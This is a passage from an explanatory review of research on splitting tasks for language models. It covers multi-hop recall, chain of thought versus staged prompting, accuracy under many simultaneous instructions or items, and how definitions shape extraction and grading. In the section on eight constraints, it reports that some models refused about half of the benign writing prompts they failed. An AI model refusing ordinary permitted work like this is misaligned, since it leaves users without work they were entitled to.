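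Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, offer a more specific explanation. They trained an eight-layer transformer on artificial facts and on some two-hop combinations of them. The model could answer new two-hop questions if it had seen the second fact as the second half of another combination, but failed if it had seen that fact only on its own.

Their analysis suggests that the model fails because its upper layers never learned to look up the second fact. When the model learns a single fact, the lower layers find the answer, and the upper layers only convert it into output. On a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers then have to do the second lookup. Zhang's team trained the upper layers further on single facts, presented in the internal form in which the bridge entity would reach them. Accuracy on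 the failing questions rose substantially without any added layers, so the model had not failed for lack of depth.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with more natural text in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered 97% of direct questions correctly but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. When the training text also included such combinations for some of the people, accuracy on new two-hop questions rose to as much as 76% for that group but never exceeded 2% for everyone else. The models had learned to combine facts about particular people but had not acquired a general skill. The largest model had 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so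 the result may not hold for big models.

Two of Balesni's other results are consistent with this. GPT-4o and the other models could often combine an invented fact with one they had learned in their original training. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, for example, a model could often name the language's creator without writing "Python" first. Its original training had probably included facts about Python in many combinations. Models could also combine two invented facts without a chain of thought if both appeared in the same training document or the same prompt.

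This evidence suggests that writing down the bridge entity helps probably more by making up for a gap in training than by avoiding a hard limit of the architecture. It replaces an unfamiliar internal lookup with an ordinary question of a kind the model was trained on. Asking a sub-question in a separate call does the same.

### Newer models that answer at once

The obstacle may be partly a matter of training, and newer models have overcome it to some extent. In tests from January 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions correctly without writing any reasoning. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% and 3.9% correctly. A typical question asked which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) The question templates combined facts that rarely appear together, and a model that always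 gave the most common answer would have scored below 5%. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

These figures are plain accuracies that include cases where the model did not know one of the facts, so they are not directly comparable with the compositionality gap. Gemini 3 Pro also has no setting that turns reasoning off, so the tests supplied the beginning of its reply to get an immediate answer and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. Counting those responses as wrong could have lowered the scores, and there is a small chance that some hidden reasoning raised them.

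Results with filler text complicate the serial explanation. Gemini 3 Pro got its best scores when the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300. Without this filler, the scores were 46% and 18%. Filler contains no intermediate answers and adds no layers, so it cannot lengthen the sequence of steps, but it does give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel. In an older experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, a model that wrote a row of dots in place of its reasoning did no better than one that answered immediately, as their theory would predict. Recent models can evidently benefit from filler, so some of the benefit of written reasoning may come from the extra positions rather than from what the model writes there.

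One version of the same tests put the facts in the prompt as lookup tables. With the question and tables repeated several times, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and over 75% of the four-hop questions. Chaining lookups within one pass is thus much easier when the facts are in the prompt than when the model has to recall them.

### Checking that the model really knows each fact

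An apparent compositionality gap can also be a gap in knowledge. A model that answers a component question correctly once may have been lucky, or may know the fact only when the question is worded a certain way. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, therefore count a wrong answer to the main question as a failure to combine facts only if the model passes two checks, which they call a double gate. The model must first answer correctly and consistently when asked about each fact in several different wordings, and then answer each sub-question correctly on its own.

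The questions concern historical dates, such as whether the telephone or powered flight came first, and involve two to 11 facts. Using only the second gate, as earlier studies did, raised the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The first gate removed 15% to 44% of the cases that would otherwise have counted as fair tests.

Some models still failed questions that passed both gates, and failure rates varied widely between models with about the same knowledge. Three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters gave stable answers about 88% to 90% of the time. On questions with two facts, Qwen3-8B never failed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 12% and DeepHermes-3 on 47%. The samples are very small, though. DeepHermes-3 gave nine wrong answers on the 19 questions that passed the gates. With four facts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 70% of 53 questions.

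The standard prompt asked for one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer, which is enough to write down two dates but may be too little for eight. When Yu and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason at length, it corrected 13 of 18 failures on questions with four facts, 7 of 10 with six and 3 of 4 with eight. But the number of facts in these questions is not the same as the number of hops. A model that has to put four events in order can recall all four dates in parallel, and only the sorting may need to happen in sequence. The extra reasoning could therefore have helped the model keep track of the facts as much as it helped with serial computation.

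Yu's team examined 251 of the failures and found that 28% were substantially correct answers with format or scoring problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's failure rate on the four-fact questions fell from 70% to 25% with reinforcement learning on questions of this type, while its knowledge of the facts hardly changed.

This model still did poorly when the prompt supplied the facts. Yu and colleagues gave it invented facts about family relations, positions and numbers, and it passed the sub-question check in only 36 of 165 cases. The paper reports a failure rate of 88.9% on those 36 cases, but the separate task figures add up to 28 failures, or 78%. Either figure is a reason not to generalise from Opus 4.5 and its lookup tables to small models.

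### Staged methods compared with written reasoning

Researchers compared two early staged methods with both immediate answers and chain of thought, so the results show the strength and the limits of the serial explanation.

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested a version of GPT-3 on joining the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning", the answer is "keg". In their method, the model first breaks the list into shorter lists. It solves "think, machine" to get "ke", and the next call includes that answer, so the model only has to add "g". The chain-of-thought prompt used the same two worked examples, but the model named every last letter and joined them all at once. The standard prompt gave only questions and final answers. The table shows accuracy in percent.

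| Words in the list | Standard | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

For four words, nearly all of the improvement over the standard prompt comes from writing the steps down, which chain of thought already does. For 12 words, least-to-most prompting leads chain of thought by 42 points, probably because each call involves only a small, familiar step. The worked examples had two and three words, and the model had to extend the method to 12. Joining 12 letters is harder than joining three, but adding one letter to an existing answer is the same task at any length. Chain of thought is unlikely to have fallen behind for lack of serial steps, since it also gets longer with the list. Giving the chain-of-thought prompt eight examples raised its score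 on 12 words only to 38.4%.

The contrast is starker on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions (here JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK). On long commands, the standard prompt scored 16.7% and chain of thought did no better at 16.2%, while least-to-most prompting scored 99.7%. The chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompts contained the same 14 translation examples, but the least-to-most prompts also had eight examples of how to break long commands into short ones. Those eight examples show how the commands fit together, information the other prompts lacked.

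On GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, the advantage was much smaller. When Zhou and colleagues had the model write the sub-questions and their answers in one reply, its accuracy was 62.39%, compared with 60.97% with chain of thought. On problems that needed at least five steps, the figures were 45.23% and 39.07%. An ordinary chain of thought already splits a maths problem into much the same steps.

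Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, came closer to a direct test of whether serial steps are enough. The task was to take the letter at a given position in each word and join the letters, so position 4 in "Herbert Alexander Simon" gives "b x o". A planner prompt sends sub-tasks to other prompts, each with its own worked examples. The first splits the name into words. The next finds the letter in each word. GPT-3 was bad at this, so that prompt uses two simpler ones. One numbers the letters of "Herbert" from 1 to 7, and the other picks out number 4. A last prompt joins the letters.

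The important comparison was between the separate prompts and a "rolled-out" chain of thought, a single prompt whose examples spelled out the same procedure, including the numbered letters. Both versions therefore wrote down the same intermediate results, but the separate prompts did better. Their accuracy stayed close to 100% as the number of words grew from three to five, while the accuracy of the single-prompt versions fell noticeably. Both approaches led to similar kinds of mistakes, such as picking the wrong letter from a correctly numbered list, but these were more common with the single prompt. Khot's team concluded that separate prompts teach the difficult sub-tasks more effectively. Each one can show examples of its own small task without the rest of the procedure.

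Another result from Khot and colleagues has even less to do with reasoning. Evaluators usually score a chain of thought on a maths problem by searching the text for a phrase such as "the answer is", but GPT-3 did not always write one. Khot and colleagues added a second call that only read the finished reasoning and returned the final number. Accuracy on a sample of 300 GSM8K problems rose from 36% to 50.6%. Someone who saw only the two scores could easily mistake the gain for better arithmetic.

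The serial explanation has a limited role in ChatIE's extraction tasks. The single prompt did not ask for reasoning, so the two-stage version may have benefited from writing down the relation types first. In the event-detection tests by Parekh and colleagues, Llama 3 70B gained more from reasoning in a single prompt than from two stages, so serial steps could account for much of the gain from splitting. This explanation fits the smaller Llama 3 8B less well, because written reasoning in a single prompt lowered its score, while two stages with reasoning raised it.

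Extraction also differs from the two-hop questions because the text contains the facts, so the model does not have to recall them. In ChatIE's example about Jacques Chirac, the name and the country were in the same sentence. The single prompt surrounded that sentence with lists of relations and types, and ChatGPT had to handle all of them at once.

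## Many requirements in one prompt

A model that can meet each of several requirements separately often misses some when one prompt asks for all of them, as ChatIE's single prompt did. Splitting the task reduces the number of requirements the model must meet in each call.

Test scores can make load look worse than it is. Suppose a model meets each of k requirements with probability p, and whether it meets one has no bearing on the others. Then

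probability of meeting all k = p^k.

If a model meets each requirement independently with probability p = 0.95, it meets all of ten requirements about 60% of the time, and all of 14 less than half the time. The score drops only because the evaluator demands more at once, while the model remains just as good at each requirement.

Splitting does not reduce this part of the drop. If the model answers ten separate questions and gets each right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. Splitting raises this joint score only if the model is more accurate on each question when it gets that question alone. If accuracy on each question rises from 95% to 99%, for instance, the joint score rises from about 60% to about 90%.

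This arithmetic mostly doesn't apply to extraction scores, because F1 gives credit item by item, but each item can have several requirements. A triple in DuIE2.0, for example, had five parts to get right, counting the two entity types. A model that got each part right 90% of the time, independently, would get all five right in 59% of triples.

### Eight constraints at once

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, had 15 models write short texts under 1 to 12 constraints. The 36 types of constraint included avoiding a certain letter, writing exactly three paragraphs and making each sentence longer than the last. A program checked every constraint, and the prompts left out impossible combinations. On average, the models met a single constraint 70.7% of the time. When a prompt had eight, they met any given one 40.7% of the time and all eight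 5.7% of the time.

If successes were independent, the last figure would be only 0.407 to the eighth power, or about 0.1%. So a response that meets one constraint is more likely to meet the others. This is partly because the average covers very different models. With eight constraints in the prompt, GPT-5.5 met 80.2% of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro met 12.1%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and averaging the results gives about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 accounts for three-quarters of that.

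The rest of the gap must come from failures clustering within each model's responses. Some constraints depend on the same feature of the text, so writing the wrong number of sentences can violate several at once. Other responses failed as a whole. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts they failed. Some models left out the markers around their final answer, so the program scored their reasoning instead.

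Vasileva nevertheless describes the failures as nearly independent, because the average correlation between two constraints was only 0.067, where 1 means that they always succeed or fail together. But even a small correlation between pairs matters more when there are eight constraints. In the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated trials, this correlation raises the chance of meeting all eight from under 0.1% to about 0.5%.

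The models also got worse at individual constraints when they received several together. GPT-5.5 met 98.4% of constraints given alone. At that rate it would satisfy seven together about 89% of the time, but it did so less than half the time. Some of the loss in other models came from the limit on output length, which reasoning can use up before the answer is finished. Raising the limit increased the number of constraints that DeepSeek V4 Pro could satisfy together at least half the time from two to four.

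Telling the models to plan before writing made no consistent difference. A second call to check and correct the text let a model handle about one more constraint, and five attempts at the same prompt let it handle one or two more. Vasileva did not test splitting, which would be awkward here because one text has to satisfy every constraint. A program cannot get the right number of paragraphs from one call, get text without the letter "e" from another, and then join the results. It could have the model revise the text for one constraint at a time, but each revision might break a constraint that the text already met. Extraction is easier to split because separate calls can list the people and the places without affecting each other.

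### Separating lost ability from strict scoring

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *When Instructions Multiply*. Their ManyIFEval benchmark has 216 writing tasks, each with versions that add one to ten compatible instructions, such as a minimum word count or a ban on commas. The table shows some of their results in percent. The last two columns give p^10, where p is first the success rate for one instruction alone and then the per-instruction success rate when there were ten.

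| Model | One alone | Each of ten | All ten | p^10 from "one alone" | p^10 from "each of ten" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100 | 98 | 78 | 100 | 82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 93 | 48 | 60 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 92 | 38 | 60 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 94 | 85 | 21 | 54 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96 | 87 | 19 | 66 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95 | 75 | 2 | 60 | 6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 95% with one instruction to 48% with ten. Strict scoring, which requires a model to follow every instruction, would alone have lowered its score to 60%, and its success rate on each instruction fell by only two points. Qwen2.5-72B also started at 95% but fell to 2%, and most of that fall, from the expected 60% to 2%, was a real loss of ability. Splitting the task into stages could therefore recover much more for Qwen than for Claude. These estimates of how much each model lost to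 scoring and how much to ability are rough, because the prompts with one instruction and those with ten contained different mixes of easy and hard instructions.

Harada and colleagues predicted how often six models would follow every instruction in a prompt by multiplying together the success rates for each type of instruction. For prompts with ten instructions, the predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average when the rates were measured on one instruction at a time, but by two points when they were measured alongside nine other instructions. Adding instructions therefore lowers the success rate on each one, and the product of these lowered rates is close to the rate at which models follow all ten.

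The StyleMBPP benchmark adds up to six style rules to Python programming problems. GPT-4o followed 93% of rules given alone and 94% when there were six, so adding rules didn't make it worse at following each one. Its score for following every rule still fell from 93% to 68%, because breaking any one rule fails the whole program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 80% of the rules when there were six, but followed all six in only 1% of its programs. Most of its failures came from one rule, a limit of 79 characters per line, which it followed 97% of the time alone and 2% of the time with the other five. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20% on the same rule.

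Part of that drop may come from a clash between two rules rather than from the number of rules. Another rule required the MIT License notice, whose standard text contains a line of 78 characters. Adding a comment mark and a space makes that line too long. A model can avoid this by breaking the line somewhere else, but it has to notice the problem, which doesn't come up when it gets either rule alone.

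The size of the measured loss also depends on the grader. GPT-4o passed 65.7% of responses to prompts with ten instructions as fully correct, while the checking program passed 21.3%.

### Tens and hundreds of rules

IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues, goes much further, asking a model to write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 given words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when given 500. Each word is counted separately, so strict, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the low score. Some reasoning models, including o3, stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then declined quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost most of its accuracy early. At high word counts, most errors were omissions.

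Eliav's *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) had five models write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules, mostly words to include or avoid. The table shows, for three of the models, the percentage of essays that followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

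A model can score zero at 80 rules and still follow most of them. If it followed each rule 95% of the time, it would write a perfect essay less than 2% of the time. But the models also got worse at following individual rules as more were added. Sonnet 5's score at ten rules implies that it followed each one about 99.4% of the time. At that rate, 77% of its essays would be perfect with 40 rules and 60% with 80.

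Eliav also wrote the same rules as a bulleted list, plain lines, running prose and a table, and put them either in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the user's message. None of these changes prevented the fall to near zero at 80 rules, and no format was reliably best. With 160 rules, the share of rules followed rose 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and fell 8.7 points for Gemini Flash when the rules were moved to the user's message. Gemini Flash also did much worse with prose and tables at 40 rules, often because it replied with a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of an essay.

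Adding rules to an essay also makes it harder to write. Even a person who remembered every rule perfectly would find it hard to fit 60 required words into a short text. Kutomanov therefore used a task in which rules cannot interfere with one another. The model copies a meaningless text and replaces certain words, and each rule gives one word and its replacement. Across 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When every word in the text had to be replaced, it could handle only 18 or 19. The model made more mistakes with more rules even though the rules could not interfere with one another, but Kutomanov tested only this one small model.

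Prompts in real software mix many kinds of requirement. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected long instructions from working AI agents, and models' performance on these also generally fell as the instructions got longer or contained more constraints. The paper suggests dividing such tasks into sub-tasks with shorter instructions.

### One question about many items

A prompt can also overload a model by asking one easy question about many items. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested 16 models on eight such tasks, such as counting the positive film reviews in a list. The researchers first gave each model the items one at a time and kept only those that every model got right. They then put 2 to 2,000 of these items in one prompt and asked for the total.

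Accuracy fell slightly with roughly 20 to 100 items and noticeably beyond 200. With 1,000 or more, no model gave the right total more than 40% of the time. Every item was easy enough for all of the models, so the failures came from handling the items together.

This is strict scoring again, since a count of 499 is as wrong as a count of 12 when the answer is 500. A model that classified each item correctly 99.9% of the time would get all 1,000 items right only 37% of the time, though two opposite mistakes can cancel out in the total. To see how many items the models got wrong, Chen and colleagues had 12 of them write an answer for every item before the total. When Gemini 2.5 Flash got items wrong, it averaged between five and six mistakes, so its count was often close. Grok 4 Fast averaged 117 mistakes.

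Some failures had nothing to do with judging the items. Models sometimes classified every item correctly but added up the answers wrongly, an error that a counting program would avoid. At 2,000 items, nearly 30% of replies were in a form that the scoring program could not read. The models also gave little warning when they left out items. Only 27 of the 171 replies with missing items suggested working in batches.

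The decline seems to come from the number of items rather than the extra text they add. Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to every item, which raised the average length from 136 to 326 tokens, and accuracy barely changed. Among prompts with the same number of items, length had almost no relationship with success. A developer who splits a job into batches should therefore limit the number of items in each call, even if many more would fit.

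Processing each item in a separate call and counting the answers with code would have worked almost perfectly in this experiment, because the researchers had selected items that the models got right when given one at a time. This method would work less well on unselected data. Before the selection, single-item accuracy was above 93% for every model and task, but even 99% accuracy would leave about ten mistakes in 1,000 items.

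### Sixteen document types in one prompt

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested load in an extraction task in *Visual Information Extraction from Documents via Classification-Guided Large Vision-Language Models*. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that accepts images, to read scanned documents from a Chinese bidding platform. The documents came in 16 types, including business licences, degree certificates and identity cards, with four to 11 facts to extract from each.

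In the single-prompt version, every prompt contained the fields, background, layout hints and worked examples for all 16 document types, so the model had to recognise the type and apply the right part of the prompt. In the two-stage version, a classifier first identified the type, and the prompt contained only the material for that type. The classifier serves much the same purpose as ChatIE's filter for relation types. F1 was 68.42 for the single-prompt version and 86.43 for the two-stage version.

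The universal prompt contained all the shorter prompt's examples, so better examples don't explain the shorter prompt's higher score. Li and colleagues also tried a type-specific prompt with the fields but without the examples, background or layout hints. It scored 79.65, still 11 points above the universal prompt. The model evidently did better with no examples than with the right ones mixed in with those for 15 other types.

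Li and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant text diluting the model's attention. Each transformer layer gives the earlier tokens weights that add up to one, so every irrelevant token could leave less for the relevant ones. Dilution is plausible but not inevitable, because a trained model can give irrelevant tokens weights close to zero. Li and colleagues did not measure the weights.

The classifier may also have supplied knowledge that Qwen lacked. It was a separate image model trained on labelled documents from the same platform, and a keyword search helped it distinguish certificates that look almost identical. Its F1 was 98.45. Some of the 18-point gain could therefore come from giving Qwen the document type rather than from making its task smaller. A simpler classifier, which compared each image with a set of labelled ones and needed no further training, led to nearly the same extraction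 score, 85.79, but it also added outside information.

If the classifier chooses the wrong document type, Qwen receives the wrong list of fields. That risk was worth taking here because, even if every misclassified document scored zero, the classifier could be wrong about roughly one document in five before the two-stage version did worse than the universal prompt.

In the earlier study of wills, the extraction prompt still listed every type even after the classification step, and F1 rose by at most about seven points. The gain may have been larger for the bidding documents because the irrelevant types were removed, though the models and tasks also differed. Li and colleagues could have measured how much of that gain came from removing the irrelevant instructions by also testing the universal prompt with the classifier's answer added. Qwen would then have been given the document type but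 would still have had to find the right instructions among all 16 sets.

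## Sub-questions that tell the model what a label means

Sub-questions can also raise a score by giving the model information it did not have, a mechanism called specification. Whoever turns a category into yes-or-no questions has to decide what belongs in it, and the questions then contain those decisions. For example, ChatIE's second-stage questions included the kinds of entity that each relation links, which its single prompt left out. If sub-questions beat a prompt that gives only the label's name, the improvement may come from the definition they contain, which might have worked just as well in a single prompt.

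Several studies show that clearer definitions can raise accuracy. Few compare giving a definition in one prompt with splitting the same definition into separate questions, and the closest comparisons show small or mixed effects.

### One definition in three versions

Suppose a housing company uses a model to find emergencies among tenants' repair requests. The company counts a problem as an emergency if the tenant cannot stop it and it either endangers people or is damaging the building. One tenant writes, "Water was pouring through the kitchen ceiling until I shut the main valve." Under the company's rule this isn't an emergency, because the tenant has stopped the leak, though many people would call it one.

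The company could put the task to the model in three ways. The accuracy figures here are invented.

| Version | What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | One prompt: is this request an emergency? | 70% |
| Full definition | One prompt: the same question, with the company's rule | 86% |
| Separate questions | Three calls: does the problem endanger people, is it damaging the building, and can the tenant stop it? Code then applies the rule | 89% |

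Adding the full definition to the label keeps the task in one call, so the 16-point gain comes from the definition. Splitting that definition into separate questions adds no new rule, so the last three points come from the splitting. A study that left out the single-call version with the definition would report a 19-point gain from splitting the task, although 16 of those points came from the definition.

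If the middle version had instead scored only 72%, most of the improvement would have come from staging, because the model would have needed the rule but hardly been able to use it until someone split it up. Telling these two situations apart requires testing the full definition in one prompt.

Even the comparison between the full definition and the separate questions changes more than one thing, because with separate questions the model writes more text in total and code combines the answers. Putting all three questions in one prompt would show whether making separate calls affects the results.

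The model's mistakes in the label-only version are weak evidence about its ability, because it may have read "emergency" in an ordinary way that differs from the company's. A high score can mislead too, as *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out. If the definition and the everyday meaning of the label lead to the same answers, accuracy cannot show which one the model used. The paper tests this by pairing labels with the definitions of other categories, which will change the model's answers if it follows the definitions.

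### Prompts that leave out the task

A prompt is underspecified when it leaves out information the model needs to understand what it should do. Some prompts in published experiments omit even the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such omissions matter. One of its minimal prompts for film reviews was the review followed by "All in all, the film was", which the model had to continue. Its instruction prompts told the model to determine the sentiment and listed the options, negative and positive.

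Pecher and colleagues tested ten prompts of each kind on seven datasets. They used five small open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, each in a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. When they scored the text the models wrote, the minimal prompts often did no better than random guessing, as one would expect if the models just continued the review.

Researchers often avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the label words. With minimal prompts, these probabilities were typically between 10^-5 and 10^-31, so researchers were comparing words the model was almost certain not to write. On multiple-choice questions, which list the options, instruction prompts raised average accuracy by only about three points but reduced the spread between wordings from 20–30 points to 2–3. Much of what looks like sensitivity to wording may therefore come from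 prompts that leave the task unclear.

Instructions did not always help. On AG News, a dataset of news articles to sort by topic, every model did better with the minimal prompts. Some of the smaller and older base models also did worse with instructions on other classification tasks, perhaps because they could not handle the longer prompts. Worked examples can specify a task without stating any rule, and adding two for each category helped most consistently.

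Pecher and colleagues also trained a classifier to read the correct label from the models' internal states. On film reviews and news, the classifier did almost as well when the models received minimal prompts as when they received instructions. The models had evidently processed much of the relevant information, even when they did not give the right answer. This does not prove they could have given it, because the classifier learned the task from labelled examples.

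The instruction prompts named the labels without defining them, like the label-only version in the housing example, so these results cannot show how much a definition adds.

### Rewriting a definition without splitting the task

In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) changed only the definitions in codebooks, the written rules that researchers give to people who label texts. One codebook sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 types of event, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst on the type "Other".

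The codebook defined "Other" mostly as whatever did not fit elsewhere. It also allowed annotators to label any body found with bullet wounds as an assassination, even if nothing in the report suggested that the killer had targeted that person. Tai and Li wrote positive conditions for "Other" and required evidence of targeting for an assassination. On 1,045 reports not used to find these problems, F1 rose from 0.429 to 0.535 for "Other" and from 0.725 to 0.771 for riots, although the definition of a riot had not changed. In the development data, fewer riots ended up in "Other" after the change. The average F1 across all 12 types hardly changed, so the new definitions mostly helped the categories with unclear boundaries.

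The model also relied partly on the labels' names. When Tai and Li replaced the names with codes such as L001 but kept the definitions, F1 for "Other" fell. The same change made little difference in a second codebook, about politicians who claim credit for decisions at European summits.

That second codebook also shows how much a written definition can leave out. The original project's trained annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Independent annotators who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many difficult cases through training and discussion. Because the codebook is underspecified, a prompt that contains all of it can still be underspecified too.

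A definition that works well for one model may work less well for another. Tai and Li revised the definition of one credit-claiming category to suit Google's Gemma 4 31B, which raised Gemma's F1 on that category by 0.044. The same revision lowered Llama's average F1 across the categories by 0.035.

### Clearer questions about mammograms

Medical records are a common use for this kind of extraction, and several studies have tested how the wording of a question affects the answers. Dennstädt, Fauser and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing a Resource-Light and Low-Code Large Language Model System for Information Extraction*, used five open models to fill in a 79-field form from German mammography reports. Their software asked about one field at a time throughout, so the number of stages stayed the same.

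The default prompt was a general instruction to classify the text, with the field's name and the allowed answers inserted. The adapted prompts identified the text as a German mammography report and included a precise question about each field. The researchers compared the models' answers with 1,533 values that doctors had assigned to 61 reports. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Default | Default with chain of thought | Adapted |
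|---|---|---|---|
| Rombos | 72.9 | 76.3 | 85.3 |
| Lamarck | 68.5 | 72.1 | 81.6 |
| Li | 64.7 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Solar Preview | 61.6 | 55.3 | 64.7 |
| Phi-4 | 59.2 | 49.8 | 65.0 |

The adapted prompts improved every model by 3.1 to 13.1 points. Chain of thought gave smaller gains to three models and made the other two worse. Staging cannot explain the improvement from the adapted prompts. Much of it probably came from clearer questions, but the new prompts also had a different layout, which may have helped. Dennstädt and colleagues did not test the new wording on a second set of reports, so the gains might be smaller elsewhere.

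Accuracy was among the lowest for fields that describe findings in the breast. The two doctors who labelled the reports also agreed least on these fields. Some of the questions may have had no clear answer.

### Yes-or-no questions about lung disease

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (Chen, Maddali and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of question on notes from 100 patients at a clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that often scar the lungs. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 97.5% on ten yes-or-no questions, but scored 91.1% when it had to choose among seven categories of the disease in a single prompt. The smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 97.0% and 88.0%.

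The two tasks differed in more than splitting, so these figures may not show a benefit from it. The yes-or-no questions covered matters such as hospital stays and worsening symptoms as well as diagnosis. A doctor had also refined them over three to five rounds on ten other patients' notes, while the seven-category prompt had no such refinement of its own. Guessing correctly is also easier with two possible answers than with seven.

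Answering each question with 97.5% accuracy also would not guarantee a better diagnosis. If the model answered one yes-or-no question for each of the seven categories with that accuracy, and its errors were independent, it would get all seven right for only 84% of patients, below the 91.1% it achieved with one prompt.

The way Chen and colleagues developed their questions is better evidence that sub-questions help by telling the model what a label means. They first asked whether the note explicitly stated that the patient had interstitial lung disease. Simple questions like this did poorly, though the paper gives no score for them. The final prompt contained detailed rules. For example, the model had to answer yes if the patient was taking either of two named drugs, and to follow the section with the doctor's assessment and plan if parts of the note conflicted.

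Three lung specialists then used the same prompts to produce the answer key, so the rules also determined which answers were correct. A model given only the simple question might give a medically reasonable answer and still be marked wrong because it had never received those rules.

### Prose, evidence and questionnaires

*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, June 2026) comes closer to testing the format of the questions on its own. It used three prompts for filling in a form from hospital discharge summaries, all with the same fields and allowed answers. The first described the task in prose. The second told the model to quote evidence for each field before answering. The third was a questionnaire, with a narrow question and a list of options for each field.

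Murin had no answer key and measured only how often the prompts led to the same answers. The study therefore cannot show whether the questionnaire was more accurate than the prose, and all three prompts could lead to the same wrong answer.

Seventeen of the fields allowed the answers "yes", "no" and "not documented". On 1,500 summaries, the typical agreement between two prompts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.69 for the small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and 0.68 for the full GPT-5.4. Like alpha, kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

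The prompts seldom led to opposite answers. In a larger sample of 6,500 summaries, 1.9% of the disagreements were between "yes" and "no", while 68.6% were between "no" and "not documented". Murin's rules reserved "no" for explicit denials in the summary, but the prompts still led to different answers when the summary didn't mention something. Merging "no" with "not documented" raised agreement on the 1,500 summaries to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the full one. Someone who only needs to know whether a finding is present could ignore most of these differences.

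The form of the questions probably had a larger effect at first than these figures suggest. Before the main comparison, Murin had a model revise the parts of the questionnaire that consistently produced different answers from the other two prompts. This reduced the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75.

The model had to choose the main reason for admission from 47 options. Switching between prompts changed the full model's choice in about one summary in eight, while switching between the small and full models changed the choice in nearly half.

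### Grading one criterion at a time

Evaluators increasingly use language models to grade other models' work. The grading model, called the judge, often receives a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether an essay supports its claims. Replacing one overall grade with a list of criteria can both split the task and define what the grade means, as yes-or-no questions do in extraction.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, kept the definitions the same and varied only whether the rubric was split. Three inexpensive models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, judged texts either on one criterion per call or on the whole rubric in one call. Separate calls are meant to prevent a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the grade for another. The models judged 5,003 text-criterion pairs from nine sets of texts that people had already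 graded.

The researchers compared these three judges with Jev, a classifier whose verdicts stayed fixed, on nine sets of texts, for a total of 27 comparisons. With separate calls, the language models were significantly more accurate than Jev in four comparisons and significantly less accurate in four. With the whole rubric, they were more accurate in three and less accurate in four. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for the OpenAI and Google models.

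Splitting therefore made little difference to how these judges compared with Jev. This indirect measure could miss small gains in accuracy or changes that cancelled out. But a 2026 study by Huynh and colleagues found that grading each criterion in a separate call tended to bring models' grades closer to people's in essay scoring and tests of instruction following.

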